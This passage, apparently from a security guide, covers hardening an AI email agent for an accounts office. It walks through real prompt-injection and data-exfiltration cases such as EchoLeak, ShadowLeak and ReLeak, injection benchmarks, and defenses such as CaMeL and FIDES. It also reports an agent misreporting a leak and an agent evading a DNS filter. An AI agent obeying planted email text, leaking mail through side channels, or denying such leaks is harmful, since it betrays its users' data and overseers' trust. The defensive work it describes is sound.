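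Provos calls IronCurtain a research prototype and doesn't claim that it prevents prompt injection. Its Google connection offers 128 tools across Gmail and other services, many more than the five or six operations the accounts broker needs. On Linux, the Docker Mode container shares a kernel with the trusted process. Code Mode depends on V8, which regularly needs fixes for serious security flaws.

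### A build for the accounts mailbox

The accounts agent has a tool for running code only because suppliers send spreadsheets. The company could replace that tool with a parser that turns spreadsheets into plain text, and remove any command shell as well. An attacker who hijacked the model would then control its tool calls but couldn't run programs. To attack the kernel, he would first need a flaw in the session's software, most likely in the attachment parser.

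For an agent that never runs code, the parser therefore needs the strongest sandbox, and a hardened container is enough for the session. Code Mode would be worse here because it has the model write programs when a fixed list of tool calls would do.

| Part | Where it runs | What it can reach | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment parser | A new micro-VM for each message | One message going in and plain text coming out | Network access, the broker and all other mail |
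| Session | A new container with seccomp and Landlock rules | The broker's operations, and the model through a proxy | A shell, a code tool, mailbox credentials and lasting storage |
| Broker | A separate machine | The mail service | Any code that unpacks attachments |

When a message arrives, the broker passes it unopened to a small launcher program on the session's machine. The launcher starts a micro-VM, hands it the message and accepts only plain text back, up to a fixed length. It destroys the micro-VM when the text arrives or after 30 seconds, then starts the session with that text and a broker key that works only for this session. If either sandbox fails to start properly, the launcher should stop. Some failures are silent, and only testing will find them.

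Starting a new micro-VM for each of the 150 daily messages would add 125 milliseconds per message, or about 19 seconds over the whole day, so speed is no reason to choose weaker isolation. The rented server is more likely to be the obstacle, since many rented servers are themselves virtual machines that can't run another one inside. On those servers, gVisor is the next best choice for the parser.

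Anthropic's guide includes a hardened Docker configuration that would suit the session with few changes. The container has no direct network access, no administrator privileges and a read-only file system. Its temporary folders are in memory and disappear when it stops. It can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, so a runaway session can't use up the machine's resources. Programs can't run directly from the temporary folders, but an interpreter such as Python could still read and run a script stored there. If the session's software is written in Python, Landlock can limit which files it reads and seccomp can stop it from starting other programs.

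The agent's instructions, its list of tools and the sandbox settings should all be in the read-only part, and they should change only when a person installs a new version. If the session can edit any of them, one hostile email can change how the agent treats every later one. IronCurtain likewise blocks the agent from touching its own policy files and logs. The launcher should ignore any files the session leaves behind, because opening one outside the sandbox would give the attacker another chance to exploit a parser. If the agent has to send an invoice as an attachment, the broker can take it from a folder the session can't write to.

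Starting the agent fresh for every message removes any program or altered file that an attacker left in the last session. It doesn't recall mail the attacker has already sent, and if the company let the agent keep notes, poisoned notes could carry an attack into the next session. The parser's output can also contain an injection, because the parser's sandbox protects the machine from a malicious file but doesn't make the file's text trustworthy.

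If the company later decides that the agent needs to run code, the session should move into a micro-VM as well, because an attacker who hijacked the model could then try kernel exploits without first finding a flaw in the parser. If the office can afford only one machine, the broker and each session should at least run in separate virtual machines on it.

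## Controlling where data can leave by the network

The session's container has no direct network access, but the session still exchanges text with the model and the broker, and either exchange could carry stolen mail. Egress is any path by which data can leave the session, directly or through another service. The naive build left nearly all of these paths open. A default-deny network blocks every connection except those to destinations on an allowlist, which the company writes in advance. Blocking only known malicious sites wouldn't help much, since an attacker can register a new domain in minutes.

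### One request, step by step

Tracekit Box, the system that runs each agent job in its own virtual machine, has this kind of network. Suppose the company runs the accounts session in it and allows one destination, `api.anthropic.com`, where the session's software sends its context to the model. In the design that Ghosh describes, the request would go through these steps:

1. The virtual machine has no network card. A small program inside it passes the request to a proxy on the host machine, over a channel that connects only the two machines.
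2. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist and looks up its numerical address, once.
3. It checks the address. It refuses private addresses, the host machine's own addresses, and the ones where cloud companies provide settings and credentials to rented machines.
4. It asks the signer, a separate program that the session can't reach. The signer applies the operator's policy and signs a record of its decision.
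5. If the signer agrees, the proxy connects to the address it has just checked.
6. Before forwarding anything, it reads the opening message of the encrypted connection, which gives the server's name in plain text. This name must match the one in the request.

The address check is necessary because a domain's owner decides which address its name leads to. A name that looks harmless on an approval screen could lead to the company's own file server. The owner can also change the address between lookups, so the proxy must connect to the address it checked without looking the name up again.

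The proxy checks the server name in the opening message because thousands of websites can share one address, and a session could request an allowed site and then name a different one. The proxy also refuses connections that encrypt the name, since it couldn't check it.

Traffic after the opening message is encrypted, so the proxy normally can't read it. An encrypted web request can name another site, and some hosting networks will deliver it there. Ghosh's proxy decrypts traffic to a destination only if the operator has bound a secret to that destination or turned on inspection for all allowed destinations. With full inspection on, the proxy also refuses unlisted destinations immediately, instead of waiting up to two minutes for a person to approve the request. An accounts agent that answers mail overnight should use full inspection, because nobody will be there to approve requests and the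 agent has no reason to contact a new site.

If the signer stops responding, the proxy refuses all new connections, which is called failing closed. If it let traffic through instead, an attacker could bypass the check by crashing the signer.

### Name lookups

Filters that cover only web traffic can still let data out through the domain name system (DNS). Before a program connects to a site, it normally asks DNS for the site's address, and the query passes from server to server until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore collect any data that a session puts into the names it looks up, even if a filter blocks every connection afterwards.

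Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a gap in the environment where ChatGPT runs code, which blocked direct connections to the internet but still looked up domain names. In one demonstration, the researchers used these lookups to send out a patient's identity, taken from an uploaded lab report, along with the model's medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. Replies to the lookups could also carry commands back in, which allowed remote control of the environment.

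OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. In September, according to Ghosh, OpenAI reported that a research agent in one of its training sandboxes had used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. Nobody had attacked the agent; the network filter didn't cover DNS.

Data can still leave through DNS lookups when they all go through the company's own DNS server, because that server forwards the lookups it can't answer. Docker had a flaw of this kind until 2024. Containers on a network marked as internal couldn't connect to anything outside, but in some setups Docker still forwarded their lookups.

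The reliable solution is for the session to look up no names. In Tracekit Box, the proxy does the lookups. Because a lookup alone could carry data, the proxy looks up an unlisted site only after the signer and a person have approved the connection. The accounts session needs only two sockets (connection points on its own machine), one to the broker and one to a proxy for the model, and neither requires a name.

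### Allowed destinations that pass data on

An allowlist controls where data goes first, but not what happens to it there. Some services fetch other addresses for their callers. For example, Tracekit Box's ready-made allowlist for Go programmers includes a service that fetches software packages on request. Ghosh warns that a session could relay the operator's files through that service.

Other services let anyone open an account. A session that can contact GitHub, for example, can upload files to a stranger's repository if the stranger's instructions include a token for it. One of the flaws in Docker's credential proxy allowed the same thing with any approved service. Wildcard entries add to the problem because an entry such as `*.sharepoint.com` covers every Microsoft customer's SharePoint site, including any that an attacker sets up.

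Before allowing a destination, the company should therefore check whether strangers can have accounts there and whether it will open an address that a caller supplies. Both are true of most model providers. Anyone can buy access, and many providers will fetch an image from a web address, search the web or run code on their own servers on request. So the model proxy should remove any key already in the request, add the company's own, and pass on only the one kind of request that the agent needs, with the provider's web and code tools switched off. This restriction guards against an attacker who has got code running in the session. An attacker who has hijacked only the model can't change these requests, because the session's software builds them.

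### Mail as a way out

The mail service delivers to any address in the world, so allowing network access to it lets data go anywhere. If a compromised session got the broker to send the text of 200 old invoices to a stranger, the connection log would look the same as for a legitimate reply. The broker therefore has to limit recipients, as a network allowlist limits destinations for other agents. It should check each recipient before passing the address to the mail service, because the service looks up the recipient's domain even if the message later bounces.

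A message to a permitted recipient can also leak data to an attacker. For example, a reply to a regular supplier might include a remote image, which the supplier's mail program fetches from a web address. If the attacker controls the site at that address and the address contains stolen text, fetching the image sends the text to the attacker. A link can leak data the same way even if nobody clicks it, because many companies' mail filters open links in incoming messages to check for malware. An agent that only writes drafts can also leak data, because an image in a draft can load when someone opens it for review.

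### How data left the mailbox assistants

Leaks through images are older than mailbox agents. *GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, 2024) describes the fault as general to chat programs whose model reads both private and untrusted text and which display images written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The model writes an image address that contains private data, and the user's browser sends the data out when it requests the image. GitHub fixed this by no longer displaying images from untrusted domains. Willison lists ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the earlier products with the same fault.

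Microsoft 365 Copilot already limited where the browser could load images from when the security firm Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability, which became public in June 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, by the firm's research lead, Itay Ravia, lists the 29 allowed sources. One entry covered Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch any address it was given. The browser contacted only an allowed site, but Teams then passed the data on to the attacker. Microsoft closed this path in May 2025 with a fix on its own servers. Ravia's team knows of no customer setting that could have prevented the leak.

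ShadowLeak, also from 2025, ran on OpenAI's servers rather than in the user's browser. It exploited Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads websites and connected accounts to write reports, and that could open web addresses from those servers. Hidden instructions in an email could make it send personal details from the owner's Gmail account to an outside server. The owner's firewall and security software couldn't stop this because the traffic never passed through them, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* points out. Researchers at the security firm Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Stopping an agent from composing new addresses isn't enough to prevent such leaks, because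 a later variant, ZombieAgent, leaked data through the choice among ready-made addresses, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains.

Microsoft's image rules failed again in SearchLeak, a flaw that Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise version. The rules allowed images from Bing, and SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Bing's image search would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft has fixed this flaw as well.

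On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes a leak that needed no internet connection. ChatGPT runs code for different accounts in separate containers that can't contact each other, but all of them could reach one internal server that supplied software packages. A container could attach text to a package there, and containers from other accounts could read it (TechRadar, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*). In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it on the server for the attacker's session to collect. The attacker didn't need their own server (eSecurity Planet, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*). OpenAI has closed this path.

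On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that found them, now part of Cato Networks, had also found EchoLeak. Each leak required an email to get past Microsoft's injection detectors first.

The first path was again an image. Microsoft's rules about image sources applied to the browser but not to its own services, and one of those services fetched the image's address. Infosecurity Magazine identifies the service as Bing, while TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* mentions Teams.

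For the second, Copilot wrote the data into a link in a new document, and a Microsoft background service opened the link when it processed the document. Cato's team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the data could leave even after the chat had ended.

The third path started in the sandbox where Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but TechRadar reports that it used environment variables to direct programs to a proxy. Once Copilot's code removed those settings, it could connect to the internet directly. Tracekit Box also gives its programs proxy settings, but a program that ignores them has no other route out.

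Microsoft patched the code sandbox on 17 September, the document path on 11 November and the image path on 15 November. Cato has an interest in publicising such attacks because it sells protection against them, and it knows of no affected customers. But Microsoft evidently took the sandbox flaw seriously, rating it 8.6 out of 10.

### Everything that makes a request

In several of these leaks, the obvious connection was already blocked, and the data left through something few people would have listed as a network path, such as an image search or a package server. It is more useful to count any path as egress if the session can influence what travels along it and an outsider can observe the result.

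Image loading, link previews, document scanners and shared internal services all count under this test. Web page previews also count. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes them as another way to get data out of Copilot, one that has since been patched.

| Path | How data leaves | What removes it from the accounts build |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the agent's output | A browser or mail program requests an address that the model wrote | Staff see the output as plain text |
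| Link and page previews | A program opens a link in order to display its contents | The review page has no previews |
| Document scanners | A background service opens links in a saved file | The agent can't create files or save them to shared storage |
| Shared internal services | One session leaves data where another can read it | Sessions share no package server, cache or folder |
| Name lookups | A DNS server passes the name to the domain's owner | The session looks up no names |
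| The model provider's tools | The provider's servers open pages or run code | The model proxy refuses requests that turn these tools on |
| Links in sent mail | The recipient's mail filter opens them | The broker holds messages with links to outside sites |

Many of these controls are available only to a company that runs its own agent. With a vendor's assistant, the owner can switch off features and connections, but usually can't tell which of the vendor's services open links. In the ShadowLeak and ReLeak cases, customers had to wait for OpenAI or Microsoft to block the route by which data could leave. An owner who relies on a vendor should therefore connect as few accounts as possible.

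### What plain text removes

The company can show the agent's drafts and reports to staff as plain text, on a page that loads nothing from other sites and doesn't turn addresses into links. This would have blocked the image paths in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, whatever the allowlist contained, because the page would never have requested the image. It would not have stopped ShadowLeak, ReLeak's document and code paths, or leaks through the shared package server.

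The broker should send replies as plain text too, so that the supplier's mail program has no image to load. It still has to check the text for web addresses, because many mail programs turn them into links and a mail filter may open them even if nobody clicks. The broker can allow an exact list of pages on the company's own site and hold any reply containing another address for a person to review. It shouldn't allow the whole site, because the company's web server might redirect visitors to another address contained in the link.

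Turning off remote content protects less for incoming mail. The sender chose the image's address before anyone read the message, so loading the image mostly reveals that someone opened the message, and when. Blocking the image is still worthwhile, because an attacker testing messages would otherwise learn which of them reached the agent. Converting the mail to plain text doesn't remove an injection, and a converter that tries to drop invisible text will miss some of the ways to hide it.

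In plain text, tables of overdue invoices lose their columns, and a logo or a stamp on a scanned letter disappears. This loss is small for 30 short replies a day, and a person can open the original in an ordinary mail program when the layout matters.

### The accounts agent's allowlist

The accounts agent needs very few destinations. The table assumes that the mailbox is on Gmail and that the model comes from Anthropic.

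| Part | What it may contact | What could still leave this way |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment parser | Nothing; it returns text to the launcher | Nothing directly |
| Session | The broker and the model proxy, through local sockets | Whatever those two programs pass on |
| Model proxy | `api.anthropic.com` | All the mail the agent reads, but only to the model provider |
| Broker | `gmail.googleapis.com`, the token service and the log server | Mail to any recipient that its rules permit |
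| Token service | `oauth2.googleapis.com` | Very little, since it handles no mail |

For Microsoft 365, `graph.microsoft.com` and `login.microsoftonline.com` would replace the Google entries. If approval requests reach a phone through a notification service, the broker's list also needs that service, and the company should assume the service's operator can read the requests. Software update servers should stay off the session's list, since the company can install updates by building a new container image when no session is running.

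Ready-made allowlists tend to be longer than necessary. For example, Tracekit Box's preset for Claude Code allows the model's own address and also `statsig.anthropic.com`, an analytics host that an accounts agent doesn't need.

The company should also set the hosting provider's firewall to allow these machines outgoing connections only on the port for encrypted web traffic. This is much cruder than the proxy, because Google serves many products from the same addresses and a firewall that filters by address can't separate them reliably. But the firewall runs outside the company's machines, so it would keep working if an attacker took over one of them. The rule also has to cover DNS, which uses a different port. It should allow lookups only from the proxy and the broker's machine, and only to one specified server.

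### Agents that have to browse

Some suppliers send a link to a web portal instead of attaching their invoices. An agent that follows such links needs access to sites that nobody could list in advance, and allowing that access leaves the allowlist a weak barrier. If a person had to approve each new site, and one in five of the 150 daily messages led to one, the office would get 30 requests a day. Under Tracekit Box's two-minute limit, many would expire while the bookkeeper was on the phone, and he would probably approve the rest without much thought.

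It is safer to split the work between a session that reads mail but can't browse and another that browses but can't access the mailbox. If the first could send free text to the second, an attacker could use that text to pass along stolen mail, so the broker should accept only a supplier's number from the company's own list. The browsing session then starts at the portal address stored for that supplier. Whatever it brings back is still untrusted and may contain an injection.

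If one session has to do both, a fixed list of pages and a limit on visits at least keep the leak small. Each visit to one of k listed pages can carry at most log₂ k bits of information, so n visits carry at most

n × log₂ k

bits. With 50 pages and 10 visits, this comes to about 56 bits. A 2,000-character email at 8 bits per character is 16,000 bits and would take more than 2,800 visits, so the attacker can't get the archive out this way. But a British sort code and account number have 14 digits between them, or about 47 bits, and these would fit. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can observe every visit. It also ignores timing, which could carry some more.

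The limit has to apply to every request in the session. The Hacker News describes Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's consumer Copilot that succeeded partly because the safeguards against data leaks covered only the first request.

A research assistant that has to read the open web can't do its job if it is limited to 50 pages. To keep its browsing useful, the owner can leave the mailbox disconnected and paste in the few messages the research needs. The accounts office has an easier choice, because the bookkeeper can open the portal links himself.

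## Limiting what the agent may read, send and change in the mailbox

A compromised session can still misuse the operations the agent needs for its job, even when the credential, the process and the network are under control. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar describes this as a gap that sandboxing leaves. To narrow this gap, the broker needs rules about the mail itself, written as ordinary code that compares addresses, dates and counts.

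### Rules for reading, sending and changing

The numbers below are invented, and a real office would adjust them after watching a few weeks of normal work.

| What the rule covers | Setting for the accounts mailbox | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Whose mail a session reads | Only messages that the current sender wrote or received | An attacker in a supplier's real account sees that supplier's mail |
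| Age and folder | The last 90 days, in the customer and supplier folders | Misfiled messages |
| Reading quota | 20 messages per session, 600 a day across all sessions | A patient attacker |
| Withheld mail | Password resets and login codes | Any that the broker doesn't recognise |
| Recipient | The sender of the current message, if he is one of the 60 regular correspondents | A false statement to a real customer |
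| Attachments | Only documents that the accounting system made for that recipient | The wrong document for the right customer |
| Sending quota | One reply per incoming message, six an hour | A few bad replies before anyone notices |
| Changes | Adding a fixed label, such as "answered" | Mail marked as answered that nobody has answered |

The first rule accounts for most of the reduction in what the agent can read. At 150 incoming and 30 outgoing messages a day, a 90-day window alone could leave 16,200 messages open. Even if all 40,000 stored messages belonged to the 60 regular correspondents, each would account for only about 670 on average, and a stranger would find only his own emails. The broker should apply the rule to each message rather than to whole threads, because mail services group messages partly by headers that the sender supplies, and a stranger may be able to place his email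 in someone else's thread.

The daily quota is necessary because every incoming email starts a session, and an attacker can send a hundred emails. A filter that looks for known senders and phrases will miss some password-reset emails. Registering the company's other accounts under an address that the agent can't read is more reliable, although changing them all is tedious.

The safest rule for sending is to let the agent write drafts only. Nylas, which sells email APIs, estimates that 80% of an email agent's useful work, such as sorting, summarising and drafting, can be done without the ability to send. Nylas gives no data for this estimate, but the figure is plausible for an office where a person already looks at most of the mail.

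If the agent may send mail, the broker should take the recipient from the message that started the session, after the mail service has authenticated the sender. It should ignore the `Reply-To` header and any address in the text, since the sender can write anything in both. Some invoicing systems rely on `Reply-To`, and a person can answer their messages. The list of regular correspondents should contain exact addresses. Nylas's sample code also accepts whole domains, and if one supplier used a gmail.com address, a domain entry would admit every Gmail user. Nylas's example of a sending limit, 50 messages an hour, is also much too high for an agent that sends 30 a day.

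As with forwarding rules and filters, the broker should offer no operation for adding delegates (other people's accounts with access to the mailbox) or changing automatic replies. A session that could edit an automatic reply could put stolen text in it, and the mail service would send that text to anyone who emailed the mailbox, bypassing the broker's recipient rule. The ban on deleting also has to cover moving messages to the trash, because Gmail permanently deletes them after 30 days.

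### Hijacked destinations and hijacked content

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) measures how often attackers can use an agent's permitted actions to harm its user. The benchmark has 215 scenarios across 24 simulated business services, including Gmail. In each scenario, a user makes a harmless request, and an attacking model, Claude Haiku 4.5, plants text where the agent will read it. The attacking model gets up to five attempts and uses the verdict on each to revise the next. Haiku also judges the results. In 92.1% of 178 attempts, a second judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with Haiku on whether there was harm.

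The attacker plants text that exploits details the user's request left open, and avoids crude commands such as "ignore previous instructions". For example, the user asks the agent to acknowledge any urgent email, and the attacker's email includes an instruction to confirm by writing to a particular address.

Without a separate detector, the attacks succeeded at least partly in 32.1% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models, and in 81.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. In the 12 Gmail scenarios, the rate was 25% for GPT-5.4, 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These rates are higher than a random set would give, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had worked at least partly. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. The comparison between kinds of attack is more useful here, and comes from a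 smaller run of 96 scenarios against Haiku, with three attempts each.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker changes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Destination hijack | The recipient of a permitted message | 45.5% of 22 |
| Content hijack | The text of a message to the right recipient | 82.4% of 34 |
| Link relay | A link in the agent's report to its own user | 90.0% of 40 |

Dingeto and Leeney recommend restricting replies to the source of the original message, as the accounts broker does. A destination hijack then fails whatever the model does, because an address in the email's text never reaches the sending operation. But destination hijacks were already the least successful of the three attacks. In their example of a content hijack, the agent replies to the original sender and includes an "audit token", as instructed in the email. A recipient check would allow this reply. In the accounts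 mailbox, the unwanted text might be a confirmation that the company has accepted a supplier's new bank details.

If an attacker wrote the email, fixing the recipient sends the reply straight to him, so this rule protects the archive only if another rule stops the session from reading other people's mail. Together, the two rules also make content hijacks harder. To send a customer false bank details, an attacker has to get his text into a session that the customer's own message started, for instance by having the customer forward a document.

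Two more kinds of attack, which asked the agent to set extra fields or use extra tools, succeeded at most 2% of the time on any model. In those scenarios the user's request had explicitly ruled out the extra step, with phrases such as "update ONLY the description field", so clear prohibitions in a prompt are worth writing too. Dingeto and Leeney also trained a detector that cut the success rate against Haiku from 87.1% to 11.0% in scenarios where an attack had already worked at least once.

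### One reply through CaMeL

To control content, the software has to know where each part of a reply came from. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tracks this. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use a privileged model that plans the work without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

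Suppose the company's standing instruction is to tell suppliers whether it has paid their invoices, and that the broker can query the accounting system. The plan might look like this:

```
message = get_message(new_id)
number  = ask_quarantined("Which invoice?", message.body, InvoiceNumber)
status  = look_up_payment(number)
reply(message.sender, status)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from the company's instruction alone, before anything has read the email.
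2. The interpreter fetches the message. It records that the text came from outside and that the mail service authenticated the sender.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns an invoice number. An injection can make it return the wrong number, but it can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter looks up the payment and records who may read the answer, namely the company's staff and the supplier who issued the invoice.
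5. Before `reply` runs, a policy checks that the recipient may read everything in the text. If he may not, the interpreter refuses to send it.

If a stranger asks about another supplier's invoice, the reply fails at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues discuss a riskier plan, in which the quarantined model finds a colleague's address in a chat channel and the program writes to it. An attacker could post a false address in the channel. Their extension, CaMeLoT, can reject such a plan before any of it runs if a rule requires recipients to come from a trusted source.

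Without the records, an agent with two separate models can still leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a two-model agent whose quarantined model, under injection, quotes private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. Such records stop that leak, but they can miss leaks through a plan's choices. If a plan chooses between two harmless replies based on a private note, the recipient can infer something about the note from the reply.

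An agent can also follow a correct plan but use a bad value. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that work across several requests, gives the example of a transfer that follows the user's intended steps but pays into an account the attacker chose. CaMeL needs a specific policy to prevent this, such as one requiring account numbers to come from the accounting system.

The plan also has to exist before anything reads the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that two-model designs can't handle tasks where the untrusted text specifies the actions. If one email from a supplier asks for a statement, a new purchase order number and a copy of last year's contract, a person has to deal with it unless someone foresaw that combination.

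### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which puts two labels on every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. A text made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is, and only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. For an email, the second label would naturally list the sender and recipients.

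Let R(m) be the set of people who may read message m. A reply that draws on messages m₁ to mₖ may then go only to recipients in

R(m₁) ∩ R(m₂) ∩ … ∩ R(mₖ)

If the agent has used emails from two suppliers, only the company may read a reply based on both, so the reply can't go to either supplier. The accounts broker can apply this rule without FIDES or CaMeL by treating every reply as if it drew on all the messages the broker has given the session. This is cruder than tracking each value and will block some harmless replies, but it takes very little code.

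FIDES also requires that the decision to take a consequential action be based on trusted data. It can apply a looser rule to parts of the action, so that an email's recipient must be trusted but its body may contain untrusted text. This prevents an attacker from changing where the email goes, but not what it says. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, and it hides only data that would change the label of what the planning model has already seen.

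When the planner needs information about a hidden email, it can have a quarantined model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence. The accounts agent could use the same idea for its replies. If the quarantined model only picks one of eight reply templates and extracts an invoice number, its choice of template carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The broker fills in the rest from the accounting system. An attacker could get the wrong template sent but couldn't insert a sentence of his own.

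### How well these designs work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with injections planted in the data. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, which they discounted. Their count excludes attacks that only alter a text without changing what the agent does, so the zero is weak evidence about content hijacks.

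With no attack under way, the ordinary agent completed 75.0% of the office tasks. Adding policy checks reduced this to 37.0%, because reading one untrusted email barred the agent from most later actions. FIDES completed 59.0% with the checks on. On the banking tasks, FIDES completed 52.5%, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. FIDES did better with a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1.

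According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). They ran it without any data policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating plan from data. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The strongest models had little to gain on this test, since Claude Fable 5 went from 1.5% to zero and GPT-5.5 was already at zero. The researchers warn, however, that stronger, adaptive attacks might do better against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

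The attacks that still succeeded all relied on one CaMeL agent passing text to another as an instruction, which the second agent treats as trusted. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, text planted in a database of job applicants passed through two agents without effect, then caused a third agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider, although every agent was following CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents a separate channel for outside data, after which no attack succeeded. The accounts company would face the same problem if it had one agent read mail and another send mail. As with the browsing session, the reading agent should pass on only fixed values, such as an invoice number.

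Few companies could install CaMeL or the two-model pattern ready-made. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted neither. But an office with a handful of standard replies can write the plans by hand, so it doesn't need a privileged model.

### The Rule of Two

A company that can't track its data can remove one of the agent's abilities instead. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. The rule draws heavily on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third ability also covers destructive actions.

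| Property the company drops | What the accounts session could still do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Send reminders from a list in the accounting system, at the bookkeeper's request | The agent misunderstands him and chases the wrong customer |
| Private data | Acknowledge new messages, with no access to old mail | An injection makes it confirm something false to the sender |
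| Changing and sending | Read mail and prepare drafts | A misleading draft or summary persuades a person |

The last column shows why an agent with only two of the three properties isn't necessarily safe. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection. The case in the third row has already occurred in real mail. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Barracuda found an invoice email with hidden text instructing the AI to add a fake priority task to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. The attacker was relying on an employee to act on the summary, so the assistant didn't need to send anything.

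The drafting session is still the best starting point for most offices. The Chinese guide *Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则* explains that, under the rule, an agent that needs all three properties also needs supervision or some reliable form of validation. The broker's templates can serve as validation for the accounts agent's routine replies, and a person can supervise the rest.

### What the approver needs to see

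Many approval prompts give people too little information to make a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask whether to allow an action with no context, and others show a line of raw code that a non-technical user can't judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and files and found that uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of them.

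For an email, the broker should show the approver:

- the recipient's full address, and whether the company has written to it before
- the exact text and attachments that will go out
- the original message that the reply answers
- any account number in the text, beside the one in the accounting system

The broker has to assemble this from its own records, not from the session's summary. It also has to send exactly what the person approved, which a digital signature can guarantee. If an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, someone should phone the supplier on a number the company already had, since even a careful reader can't tell a well-made fraudulent email from an honest one.

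### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In an Anthropic test that Hyrax describes in more detail, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to justify asking people less often, so it had an interest in the result, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

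People did better in another experiment, but they still approved many actions that went beyond what they had asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who relied on reviewing the agent's actions approved 40.3% of the excessive actions that prompts showed them. Participants who had first written their own permission rules approved 66.8%. The rules may not have caused the difference, because they also determined which actions produced a prompt. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

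The accounts office would find it even harder to stay alert. On the earlier estimate of one compromise every nine years, a bookkeeper who approved all 30 replies a day would read about 100,000 legitimate replies for each hijacked session.

An attacker can also deliberately tire the approver by sending too many requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this with simulated approvers. The attack worked every time when the number of requests was unlimited, and in 45% to 60% of cases for most designs when it was limited. Even without an attacker, agents tend to look for another way to do what the approver refused. The accounts broker should therefore accept only one approval request per session. If the person refuses it, the broker should end the session and leave the email for staff.

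### AgentForger and the approval settings

Requiring approval doesn't protect a mailbox if the session can switch the requirement off. The security firm Zenity Labs found a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents that let an attacker do this with one link. The flaw, called AgentForger, became public in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the link opened the page where employees build agents and ran a prompt the attacker had written into the address. The employee only had to be logged in, with access to Workspace Agents and at least one connected service such as Outlook or Gmail.

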